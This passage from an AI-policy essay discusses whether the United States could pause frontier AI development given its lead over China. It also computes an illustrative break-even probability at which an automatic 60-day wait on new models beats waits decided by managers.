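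Amodei estimates that leading American developers are at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gould and Bostock forecast that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If China did not slow down and the whole delay came off the American lead, the 60-day wait would reduce that lead by a third to two-thirds, and the 14-day wait would reduce it by 10 to 20%. These are upper estimates for any one year because the delay builds up over several generations of models.

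So a short national wait seems feasible, but a long one does not unless something also slows China. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips. He also supports three bills meant to restrain Chinese developers, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that these measures would provide enough time. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

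Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in pausing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which they could use to tell each other about a pause, but it does not oblige either of them to join one.

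### A break-even for the 60-day wait

The expected-loss formula can compare a 60-day wait that applies to every new frontier model with one that applies only if managers decide on it. The break-even is the chance p\* that a new model is dangerous to use in research, above which the automatic wait has the lower expected loss:

**p\* = tC / (tC + sD + (1 − s)M)**

Gould and Bostock's forecast helps estimate C, the harm from holding back a harmless model. If the 126-day delay is spread over six models, each wait delays progress by 21 days. The other inputs are invented, and one unit of harm equals one day of lost progress. When managers hold back a dangerous model, their delay in doing so causes 50 units of harm (D). Never holding it back causes 1,000 (M). Managers hold back 80% of dangerous models (s) and let through 80% of harmless ones (t).

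The break-even is then 16.8 / (16.8 + 40 + 200), or about 6.5%. On these numbers the automatic wait is better if more than about one new model in 15 is dangerous.

| Change | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Managers decide instantly (D = 0) | 8% |
| Managers hold back 99% of dangerous models | 22% |
| The wait also gives ground to a rival (C = 200) | 40% |
| The danger is ten times as great (D = 500, M = 10,000) | 0.7% |

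How quickly managers act makes little difference here. Their willingness to hold back a model at all and the harm done by a false alarm matter far more.

People also disagree about whether C is positive. Häggström thinks that nearly any delay is beneficial, which would make C zero or negative. The break-even would then be zero or below, and the wait should always apply. For Le Pogam, C would have to include whatever harm a regulator might do with its new powers, and nobody has estimated that.
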